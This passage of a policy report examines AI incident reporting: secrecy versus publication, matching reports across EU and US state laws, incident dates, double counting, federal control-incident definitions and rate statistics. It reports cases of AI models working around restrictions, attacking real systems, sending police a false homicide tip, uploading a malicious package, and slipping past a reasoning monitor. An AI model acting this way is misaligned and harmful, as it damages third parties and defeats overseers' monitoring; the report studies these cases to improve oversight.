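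Cal OES could combine several years of reports. If companies kept reporting three incidents a year, four years would give it twelve, perhaps enough to publish a breakdown by kind. That would show which failures are most common, but comparing two four-year periods would take eight years of data. Models change every few months, so the comparison would come too late to be of much use.

Cal OES might instead read the law more loosely and decide that "anonymized" only means leaving out the names of companies and models. It could then publish every breakdown in the table. Readers would identify some companies, mostly in cases the press had already covered. Either reading can produce a usable series if the office keeps to it. If it published detailed tables in 2027 and then removed them after a developer complained, the series would stop after one year.

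### The case for secrecy

Publishing everything would solve the problem of the missing breakdowns, but it could do real damage and might leave the authorities with worse data.

The clearest danger of publishing reports is to security, because a good report on an escaped model describes the weakness it exploited, and other companies may have the same weakness. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* describes SAFE, a proposal for reporting incidents with AI agents that is backed by more than 120 organisations. SAFE would require companies to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, the agent's use of tools and its permissions. Investigators need this evidence to understand what happened, but an attacker could use it to repeat the incident.

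Reports can also contain trade secrets. Explaining why a model deceived its developer may reveal how the company trains its models, or that it is using an unreleased one internally. But companies also have an incentive to exaggerate how much of a report is secret. CalMatters describes trade secret claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models, and an emergency services office may struggle to tell whether a claim protects a valuable secret or just hides an embarrassing fact.

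The argument about candour matters most for a trend, because it affects what companies write down. All three states require a developer to give the reasons why an incident qualifies. For deception, the developer must state in writing that its model subverted its controls in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That statement would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. If such statements became public, companies would have lawyers draft every report, describe incidents more briefly and vaguely, and classify more borderline cases as not reportable. The published series might then fall because companies had become more careful about what they admitted.

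Companies that follow recent federal guidance will produce more documents that could end up in court. Hoefer explains that the voluntary practices published in October include keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes and writing reports on what went wrong. These records will help companies understand their failures, but will also make it easier to establish who knew what.

The confidentiality rules in the state laws do not fully resolve these worries. They keep reports from the public, but the reporting sections do not bar the use of a report in court, and the official who enforces the law can see it. In Illinois, companies must send each report directly to the Attorney General, who can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. A company that candidly reports that it had not installed a safeguard it promised may be giving the Attorney General evidence for a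 fine of up to $1 million. In the EU, the Commission has assured companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal also mentions. This is some comfort, but the facts in the report could still hurt the company.

Some of the tension comes from expecting one report to serve several purposes. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that mechanisms that confuse them serve none of these purposes well. The industry has an obvious interest in keeping government reports short, but the distinction is useful for trend data too. If engineers can exchange technical details through a separate confidential channel, the report to the government can be brief and standardised, which is what someone counting incidents needs.

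### Aviation's protections and safe harbours

American aviation's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System tries to separate learning from punishment. According to TinyFish, pilots' reports go to the space agency NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees the report, so a pilot can describe a mistake without admitting it by name to the regulator. NASA also gives the pilot proof of having filed the report.

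AI incident reporting could copy parts of this. A state could have a university or research agency receive the reports, and leave the Attorney General to learn about violations in other ways. Proof of filing would be easy to provide. Removing identities would work less well than in aviation, because a description of a near collision could fit many pilots, but a description of a frontier model attacking a software registry might fit only one or two companies. The reporting system would also have to protect companies, which have legal departments and large sums at stake, as well as individual employees.

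A legal safe harbour would address the fear of liability more directly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. For a voluntary framework, it also suggests a kind of bond that rewards honest reporting without giving anyone immunity. Developers would pay money in advance and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith.

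GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how many more reports companies would file under such protection, or how often they would abuse it. A broad safe harbour could let a company escape the consequences of a serious failure by reporting it. A narrower one would only stop courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence, so victims could still prove their case with logs, witnesses and other documents. The narrower version seems better because companies would have less reason to stay silent and would still have a reason to prevent harm.

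Testing this in one state would be difficult because the same few companies report to California, New York and Illinois. Protection in Illinois would not reassure a developer that has to send a nearly identical report to California. The three states would need to run the pilot together, or the federal government would have to create it. Analysts would also have to mark the start and end of the pilot as series breaks. If the pilot worked as intended, reports would rise when it began because companies were reporting more honestly, not because models had become more dangerous.

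### Publishing coded fields

Much of the case for secrecy concerns details that a trend does not need. To find out whether companies are fixing failures faster, an analyst needs to know if a repair took less than a week, less than a month or longer, but not what the engineers changed. Authorities could turn each report into a short row of coded fields, with a fixed list of options for each:

- kind of incident
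- range of harm
- testing, internal use or public release
- who discovered it (the developer, a victim or someone else)
- time from incident to discovery, in broad ranges
- time from discovery to repair, in broad ranges

These fields would not reveal source code or unpatched weaknesses. Whoever designs the form would have to choose them carefully from the start, because nobody can publish data that the form did not collect.

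Coded fields protect security and trade secrets well, but they are less effective at hiding which company had an incident. In the example of the five developers, readers could still recognise B's incident from its coded row. Delaying publication by two years might help, since companies would probably have fixed the weakness by then, though some lawsuits would still be under way. Companies could also agree to the release of coded rows for incidents they have already acknowledged publicly, as they would lose little by it.

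Giving vetted researchers access to the full reports would avoid more of the identification problem. A researcher could read the reports under a confidentiality agreement, check whether companies applied the definitions consistently, and publish only conclusions that the authority had checked for revealing details. A finding such as "Repairs were faster this year than last, and companies did not change what they reported" would identify nobody but would be more informative than a published total of three incidents. Readers would have to trust the researcher, however, because they could not repeat the work. Giving two independent teams access would reduce that problem.

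Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar argument about the EU, that confidential but enforceable access can serve both transparency and secrecy. It discusses access for regulators, so it supports access for researchers only by analogy. Article 78 leaves some room for researcher access because its confidentiality duty covers anyone involved in applying the Act. The Commission could probably hire researchers to analyse the reports under that duty, but Article 78 gives researchers no right to demand access.

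This would be harder in California. The state's statute lists the bodies that may receive incident reports and doesn't include independent researchers, so Cal OES would have to hire them as staff or contractors, or the Legislature would have to amend the law. Legislators are already considering changes to incident reporting and could add researcher access and a minimum set of coded fields to the same bill. New York may not need a bill, because its financial regulator can consider new publication requirements by rule before the first annual report is due in January 2028.

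## Matching reports made under different laws

From January 2027, a large AI developer may have to report the same failure to the AI Office and to three American states. To compare or combine these reports, an analyst has to work out which fields mean the same thing, which dates each report contains and which reports describe the same event. Coded fields would make this easier only if the authorities agreed on the codes.

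### What each form contains

The EU has one form for high-risk systems and another for systemic-risk models. The European Commission released a draft of the high-risk form in September 2025, and *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists alignment with the OECD's common reporting framework as an aim. The OECD framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident but doesn't require companies to file reports. Governments can build the criteria into their own forms, and analysts can use them as a neutral format for converting other records.

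The systemic-risk report is the most detailed of the legally required reports. It has nine items, according to act legal, and the initial report must cover seven of them: the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The other two, a root cause analysis and related patterns from the company's monitoring, can follow. Those patterns may include data on near misses.

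California requires only four items in a report. Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't list what a report must contain, and the Commission's form is still a draft. The high-risk column below therefore shows what a provider must establish to comply with the article.

| Field | EU high-risk systems | EU systemic-risk models | California | OECD framework | Can analysts match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
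| Type of harm | One of the Act's four harms | Harm and who suffered it | Only within the reasons it qualifies | Harm type | Convertible |
| Severity | Whether it passes the legal threshold | Within the account of the harm | Only within the reasons it qualifies | Severity level | Convertible, roughly |
| Cause | Provider must investigate | Root cause analysis | Not required | Can go in the description | Missing in California |
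| Model or system | System | Model | Not required | System | Missing in California |
| Corrective action | Provider must take it | Response, taken or planned | Not required | Can go in the description | EU only |
| Date of the incident | Part of the investigation | Start and end | One date | First known occurrence | Yes, using the start date |
| Dates of detection and repair | Deadline depends on detection; no set repair date | No separate items | Not required | Can go in the description | Mostly missing |

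The date of the incident is the only field that comes close to matching everywhere. Types of harm overlap only partly. California has no category for discrimination or environmental damage, and the EU has none for a model that deceives its developer. A series limited to events that qualify under both laws would consist mostly of deaths and injuries caused by frontier models, and it might stay at zero for years. Keeping every event and recording which laws it falls under is more useful.

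Severity is easier to compare across laws when reports contain plain facts rather than just legal labels. A small cut is a bodily injury in California but probably not serious harm to health in the EU, and a label such as "injury" or "serious" hides that difference. The number of people killed, treated in hospital or otherwise affected can be converted to any severity scale later, including new ones.

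Causes are harder to match, because people can reasonably describe the same failure differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude models attacked real systems on the open internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. One authority might code the cause as human error, and another as the model's behaviour. Reports would avoid this dispute if they had one field for the condition that made the failure possible and another for the action that did the damage.

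The two European forms also identify different things, one a product and the other the model inside it. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) proposed at a US government workshop that authorities link registries of AI systems to incident reports to trace a system through its whole life. If the registry recorded which model each product used, analysts could see, for example, that failures in four hiring tools all involved the same model.

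An authority can sometimes fill in a missing field later if the company still has the evidence. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. GovAI recommends that laws specify what data frontier developers must preserve. With such a rule, Cal OES could add a question about causes in 2029 and ask companies to answer it for earlier incidents, though it might need new powers to require answers.

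### Five dates in the Philadelphia case

To judge whether companies are fixing failures faster, an analyst needs five dates:

- occurrence, when the AI system fails or does something it should not
- detection, when the company notices
- report, when the company tells an authority or a victim
- containment, when the company stops the failure from continuing, even if the fault remains
- verified fix, when a test shows that the repair works

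The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police is one of the few cases in which most of these dates are public. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police heard about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

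On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This was containment, since it left the fault in place but kept the tests from reaching a police website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that Anthropic had revised its evaluation process. That is a repair, but the revision alone does not show that the fault is fixed.

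The tip probably did not meet either the European or the Californian definition. If it had, the forms would have captured these dates:

| Date | Philadelphia case | EU high-risk systems | EU systemic-risk models | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July | Yes | Yes, as the start date | Yes |
| Detection | 28 September | Probably, to check the deadline | Only if the company mentions it in the chain of events | Only if volunteered |
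| Report | 7 October (to the police) | Date the authority received its own report | Date the authority received its own report | Date the authority received its own report |
| Containment | By 9 October | Perhaps, as corrective action | Perhaps, in the response | Only if volunteered |
| Verified fix | Not public | No set item | Roughly, from the final report | Only if volunteered |

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident and another nine to tell the police. If it had also filed a report with California on 7 October, it would have met the state's 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. But the state's record would show an incident on 18 July and a report 81 days later, so Anthropic would appear to have missed the deadline by more than two months. Most of those 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so shortening the delay would mainly require better monitoring.

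For some incidents, the "end date" on the systemic-risk form differs from the date the fault was repaired. The false tip lasted only minutes, so its start and end dates would both be 18 July, but the fault that produced it remained for months. An analyst who treated the time between those dates as repair time would wrongly conclude that Anthropic fixed the fault the same day. A hiring tool that rejects applicants unfairly does harm until somebody switches it off, so its end date is close to the date of containment.

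The final report is a better guide to how long a fix took, because it is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. But one company may consider an incident resolved when it disconnects the model, and another only when it has tested a repair. Their reported times to fix could differ by months even if their engineers worked equally fast.

Verifying a fix is also less clear-cut for AI models than for most machines, because a model can behave well many times and then fail. Suppose engineers recreate the conditions of a failure 300 times after a repair and the failure never recurs. The model could still be failing about 1% of the time, since a model with that failure rate would pass 300 independent runs in about one case in 20. Fortune reports that Anthropic said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which is a commitment to make failures rarer,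 not to eliminate them. A record of a verified fix should therefore give the number of test runs as well as the date.

GovAI recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures, with a follow-up to check that they carried them out. For trend data, the follow-up could also supply the date each repair was finished, which companies have the least reason to record. The authority would need a test for finished repairs that does not become easier from year to year, because an easier test would make repairs seem faster.

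Averages can mislead even when the reports give complete dates. When a company searches its old logs, as Anthropic did with the 481 million transcripts that The Next Web mentions, it finds failures that happened months ago, and its average time to detection rises. For time to fix, analysts also have to include incidents that are still open, because the repairs already completed for the most recent year will be mainly the easy ones.

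### One event, several reports

A single incident that qualifies in the EU and all three states and takes ten weeks to resolve could produce eight documents. California and New York would each receive one report, and Illinois would receive two because the Attorney General gets one directly. If the developer had signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office would receive an initial report, updates after four and eight weeks, and a final report.

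Counting incidents instead of documents solves only part of the problem. If one incident is reported to four authorities, each would still correctly add it to its own total, and anyone who added up the four totals would count it four times. The anonymised totals don't give readers enough information to correct this. If California and New York each published three incidents and Illinois published two, there could have been anywhere from three to eight different events.

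Authorities may also disagree about where one event ends and another begins. Anthropic's 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August according to EconoTimes, could count as one event, two or 20. In the tests that The Next Web describes, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs.

Counting by cause would keep the 20 applications together, but a broad cause can cover almost every failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories, including exploiting a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune reports that Anthropic regards most of these behaviours as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. If persistence counted as one cause, the visa applications and the police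 tip might be counted as a single incident. A sensible compromise is to group failures only if they share a system, a task and an immediate cause, and to record the number of separate actions and victims in each group.

The best remedy for double counting is a shared event identifier. The developer would create a random code when it first reported an incident and put the same code on every later report, to any authority. Software security already does something similar by giving each known flaw a public "CVE" number, so that companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. If investigators later found that two codes referred to the same AI incident, they could link them without deleting either record.

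States could use the identifier without sharing confidential reports. A developer reporting to New York could also list the other authorities that have the same incident on file. New York could then publish "three incidents, of which two were also reported to California". Readers adding the two states' totals would know to subtract two. They would not learn which company was involved unless they could infer it from the small numbers.

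Without an identifier, analysts have to match reports by their contents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly changed its cyber incident form in November 2026 to help spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The new form collects details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). If two victims describe their intrusions in the same terms, an analyst can more easily see that one attacker may be behind both.

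Similarity between two reports is weaker evidence that they describe the same incident when AI agents are involved. Thousands of copies of one model may use the same technique in unrelated incidents, and matching by technique would wrongly merge them. Matching by date can also fail, because a hospital might date an intrusion to the day it happened, while the agent's developer might date it to the day it found the logs two months later.

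An identifier also can't connect reports if the victim doesn't know whose agent was responsible. Outside researchers were the first to make public what OpenAI's agents had done at RubyGems and on the German-language wiki. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers. If agents carried some trace of their origin, a victim could tell the developer about an incident, get the identifier and include it in the victim's own report. Agents running on downloaded open models would probably remain hard to attribute, because whoever runs them could remove the trace.

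### When the rules change

If an authority changes its definition, analysts can keep the trend comparable by coding each event under both definitions for an overlap period. Suppose California widens its definition on 1 July 2027, and companies file 24 reports in the next 12 months. If Cal OES staff find that three of those would also have qualified under the 2025 definition, the old series continues with a count of three and the new one starts at 24.

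The estimate that the new definition catches eight times as many incidents depends on only three events, so the data are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 3 to nearly 40. It is better to plot the old and new figures as two separate lines than to multiply all the old figures by eight.

Whether an overlap is possible also depends on whether the definition widens or narrows. If it widens, staff can still pick out the reports that would have qualified before, but they cannot extend the new series backwards, because companies never reported the earlier events that only the new definition covers. If it narrows, the old series stops unless the authority asks companies to keep reporting the excluded events for another year or so.

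The form also has to collect the information needed to apply the old definition. California asks companies why an incident qualifies, and under a wider law they would give only the new reason. A report might say that a model escaped its test environment without mentioning whether anybody was hurt, which the 2025 definition depends on. A few tick-box questions about injury, deception and catastrophic risk would preserve the old series with little extra work.

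New guidance can cause a break in the trend data even if the law stays the same. The Commission's final guidance on serious incidents might set "large scale" at 500 people or at 5,000. If reports include the number of people affected, analysts can apply either threshold to the same records. Two people should code a sample of reports separately before analysts rely on the result, because a difference between old and new figures could otherwise come from a change of staff.

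When the AI Office gained the power to fine companies in August 2026, companies had more reason to report, although the definition of a serious incident did not change. Overlap coding cannot correct for this, because coding the reports twice gives no information about events that companies left out before. An analyst can instead compare severe incidents with borderline ones. Companies already had good reason to report severe incidents, so if only borderline reports increased after August 2026, more cautious reporting is a more likely explanation than worse models. This check is rough, because a company could also have hidden severe incidents.

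### The federal definitions as a common vocabulary

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains definitions that could apply to reports from any jurisdiction. The document uses "super intelligence" or "SI", the current administration's term for AI.

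A control incident happens when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator stated or implied. It can occur during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

| Question | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
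|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm occur? | Yes | Yes, except for deception | No |
| Does it cover testing? | Disputed | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Yes |
| Does it cover systems that are not agents? | Yes | Yes, if they are frontier models | No |
| Does it cover failures an attacker caused? | Possibly | Some | Not if the attacker directed the action |
| Are near misses included? | No | No | Under a separate definition |

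These definitions fit the best-known incidents of 2026 much better than either law does. Hoefer thinks Anthropic's visa applications look a lot like a control incident, because the model left its practice environment. The definitions would also let analysts classify the Hugging Face breach the same way wherever it was reported.

They still leave difficult cases. In the Philadelphia test, Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip surely breaks an implied limit. It is less clear whether the tip was "significant", because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. In the misconfigured tests, Anthropic's models may have been following instructions to attack a target they had been told was simulated, so it is debatable whether their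 actions were uninstructed.

The definitions leave out several kinds of failure. An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page (a prompt injection) does not cause a control incident, because the agencies treat its actions as instructed. They treat a model with a deliberately planted hidden flaw the same way. If attackers became much better at hijacking agents, data on control incidents over time would not show it. Biased hiring tools and wrong medical advice are also outside the definition unless an agent has broken through its operator's controls. The federal vocabulary therefore suits reports about systemic-risk models but would be nearly useless for most reports about high-risk systems.

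This narrow scope was a choice, as NIST had proposed two broad categories of AI incident in an earlier presentation: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Analysts could sort all incidents into those categories and add the October definitions as a more precise code for agents. That would keep biased decisions and hijacked agents in the data, but separate from agents that broke through controls on their own.

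The practices are voluntary, so the number of reports they produce could not show how many control incidents occurred. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they emphasise unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy agents may also apply the practices, but trend data from the resulting reports would probably describe laboratories better than everyday use.

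Notifying the government is one of the ten practices, and Hoefer says the document gives developers a way to report control incidents and close calls to all three agencies. A separate White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. The task force's scope includes hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards), so its count could include events that the October definition excludes, and there could be two different federal totals for the same year.

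Some messages sent through these channels should not count as incident reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal notification of a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge. If a company tells CISA about a suspicious pattern and later files a report on the incident behind it, the two should share an identifier, but only the report should add to the total.

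The federal vocabulary also lacks a severity scale. The October document tells organisations to set up their own scoring and lists common severity scores as future work. Until those exist, one company may call an incident "moderate" that another would call "severe", so analysts should rely on facts about the damage.

More changes are likely. NIST announced in November, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), that future work would include updating its guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and exploring how organisations share incident information. Analysts who code reports with the October definitions should record the version, because a revision could create another series break.

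## Turning counts of reports into rates

Once analysts match the reports and remove duplicates, they have a count of incidents but not yet a failure rate. The count also depends on how much people use AI and on how many failures companies notice, classify as reportable and report.

### Five factors behind every count

The number of reports that an authority can expect in a year is the product of five factors:

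expected reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share detected × share meeting the definition × share of those reported

The second factor, the failure rate, is what a safety trend is supposed to measure. The three shares are the fraction of failures that companies notice, the fraction of those that meet the legal definition, and the fraction of those that companies report. Completeness combines the detection and reporting shares.

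In this hypothetical case, use of AI agents triples from one year to the next, the agents fail half as often per hour, and companies become twice as good at noticing failures.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Failures per million hours | 40 | 20 | × ½ |
| Total failures | 400 | 600 | × 1.5 |
| Share detected | 30% | 60% | × 2 |
| Share meeting the definition | 10% | 10% | none |
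| Share of those reported | 50% | 50% | none |
| Reports | 6 | 18 | × 3 |

Reports triple although each hour of use has become half as risky. (The public still experiences 50% more failures, because use grew faster than the agents improved.)

The authority sees only that reports rose from 6 to 18. It would see the same increase if the failure rate had tripled and nothing else had changed, or if companies had gone from detecting 30% of failures to detecting 90%. It cannot tell these explanations apart without outside information about the other factors.

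Dividing by exposure helps, but it removes only one of the five. In the example, there are 0.6 reports per million agent hours in both years. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that safety had not changed, even though the failure rate had halved.

The factors can also change together. A company that searches harder will mostly find milder failures, so the share meeting the definition may fall as the share detected rises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July check of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as in July, and found nothing else as serious, so any other incidents this larger search added were minor.

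Detection can get worse too. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there are no reliable scientific methods to prevent this. Anthropic found a related problem in tests of new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed its most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. A company that changes its monitoring can therefore cause a series break even if the law stays the same.

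### Choosing a measure of exposure

A measure of exposure should count the opportunities for the failure in question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) puts this as "the denominator defines the question". Anthropic's searches show how much the choice of denominator can change the rate. Three break-ins in 141,006 test runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The smaller group contains only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The larger one includes vast numbers of records from work in which a break-in was very unlikely, so its reassuring rate is a poor measure of the risk in cybersecurity tests.

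| Measure | Who holds the figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers | Ignores how much each person uses AI |
| Queries or requests | Developers | Counts a short question the same as a day-long task |
| Tokens (the fragments of text that models process) | Developers and cloud companies | Rises when models reason at greater length |
| Agent hours | Whoever runs the agents | A faster agent does more in an hour |
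| Deployed systems | Providers, and any authority with a registry | Counts a tool with ten users the same as one with ten million |

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that monthly users of Google's Gemini app rose from 400 million to over 900 million in a year, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Suppose that incidents involving the app had tripled in the same year, from 10 to 30. Incidents per user would have risen by about a third, but incidents per request would have fallen by more than half, so Google and a critic could truthfully make opposite claims about whether the app had become safer.

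The best measure of use to divide reports by depends on the kind of failure. Wrong medical advice can occur each time someone asks a question, so the number of requests is the natural measure. The number of users is better for an unhealthy attachment that builds up over months. For break-ins by agents, the best of these measures is agent hours, preferably only those in which the agent could reach outside systems. The seven Anthropic test runs behind the four break-ins each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and a count of runs would treat each one the same as a test that finishes in a minute.

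The failure rate per token can fall without users being any safer, because token counts can grow faster than actual use. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens to answer the same questions and makes the same number of mistakes, its failure rate per token falls by 90%. Token counts are convenient because Google publishes them often, and its monthly total grew from about 480 trillion to over 3.2 quadrillion in the year to May 2026. The Decoder argued that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort and was growing faster than actual use.

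Developers choose which usage figures to publish, and none of those cited here measures agent hours. The figures also differ between developers. OpenAI usually counts weekly users and Google monthly ones, so a person who opens each company's app once a month appears in every Google figure but only about a quarter of OpenAI's. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) put OpenAI's total above 1 billion in July. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief based on a Bloomberg report, put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion in December, up from 900 million in February. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that customers' direct use of its programming interface rose from 10 billion to 16 billion tokens a minute in one quarter.

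They also leave out internal use, which California's law covers and which can grow much faster than public use. According to Pichai, Google's own developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion in May. If internal incidents had risen sixfold over those two months, the rate per token would not have risen.

California already requires companies testing self-driving cars to report both their collisions and the miles driven, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) explains. Using that mileage, Abraham, Chen and colleagues found that press-reported incidents stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while incidents per million miles declined. The decline is weak evidence that the true rate fell, because a constant rate would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time by chance. But the calculation was possible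 only because the state had collected the mileage. Lawmakers could likewise require frontier developers to report agent hours alongside their incidents.

### Two attempts at a rate

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to calculate a failure rate for frontier AI from public data. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those on content moderation and banned accounts. Their usage index combines users, messages, tokens and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and usage about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by roughly 80%. The fall was between 69% and 89% whichever single data series they left out.

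Usage clearly grew faster than recorded incidents, but how far the incident rate fell depends heavily on which measures of incidents and usage are used. Public incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% over the two years. In the only comparison where both figures come from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5%, though over only one year.

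Leaving out one series at a time also can't reveal a distortion that affects several series. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest. If lawyers and company moderators also recorded a shrinking share of failures, the ratio would fall in every version of the calculation even if the technology had not improved. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive.

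A narrower question makes it easier to match failures with exposure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, require analysts to state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which events count and over what period. In their main example, they ask how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it in conversations where Americans seek support about suicide or self-harm.

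They estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million went wrong, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went wrong. Failures rose by about two thirds, but the share of conversations that failed fell from 60% to 33%. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Dividing these by the number of conversations would instead suggest that the failure rate had doubled.

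Mengesha and colleagues base these estimates on OpenAI's published figures for its own models, which they apply to every company's chatbots. Under their uncertainty model, the probability that exposure rose while the failure rate fell is only 59%, and the probability that both rose is 10%. Most of the remaining probability covers changes too small to classify. Even so, this method is more useful than a raw count because readers can see which assumption to challenge.

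### How far chance can move a small count

Even if every factor stays the same, the number of reports will vary from year to year. The Poisson distribution describes how much it varies when incidents occur independently at a steady average rate.

Suppose that an authority receives three reports a year on average. Divide the year into 365 days and give each day a 3 in 365 chance of a report. The chance of a day without one is 362/365, and the chance of 365 such days in a row is (362/365)³⁶⁵, or about 4.9%. Dividing the year into ever shorter intervals brings the answer to e⁻³, or 5.0%, where e is the constant 2.718. In general, if the average is μ, the probability of exactly k reports is

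P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of three, the formula gives a 22% chance of exactly three reports and an 8% chance of six or more. The typical variation is the square root of the average. That is about 1.7 reports when the average is 3, or more than half of it, but only 10 when the average is 100.

By the same formula, a count of zero proves little. The chance of no reports is e^(−μ), which drops to 5% when μ is about 3. An authority that receives none can rule out an expected number of reports above 3 with 95% confidence (one-sided). But this limit applies to reports. If companies detect and report a quarter of qualifying events, zero reports are compatible with an expected 12 events.

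This is also why measuring rare harms requires so much exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that showing differences in severe outcomes for self-driving cars takes hundreds of millions of miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death.

A rise from three reports one year to six the next is weak evidence that the underlying rate changed. If the rate was the same in both years, each of the nine incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like nine tosses of a fair coin. The chance of six or more falling in the second year is then 130/512, or about 25%. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than half in the true rate to a roughly twelvefold rise.

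To detect a doubling reliably, we need roughly 23 reports in one period and 46 in the next. The expected difference of 23 is about 2.8 times the amount by which chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts, which is √(23 + 46), or about 8.3. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 times that amount, and the extra 0.84 gives a real doubling an 80% chance of passing the test. At three reports a year, California would need almost eight years to collect the first 23.

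Incidents are also less independent than the formula assumes. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in misconfigured tests that one outside company had built. If incidents usually come in groups of four with a shared cause, 40 reports contain about as much information as 10 independent ones, and chance typically moves the total by about 13 rather than 6.

Controlled tests can compare models far more precisely, because researchers choose the exposure and see every run. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%. A few dozen runs per model would be enough to confirm a gap that large. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

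### Estimating the incidents missing from the file

Analysts can sometimes estimate how many events an authority missed by comparing its records with a second list. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

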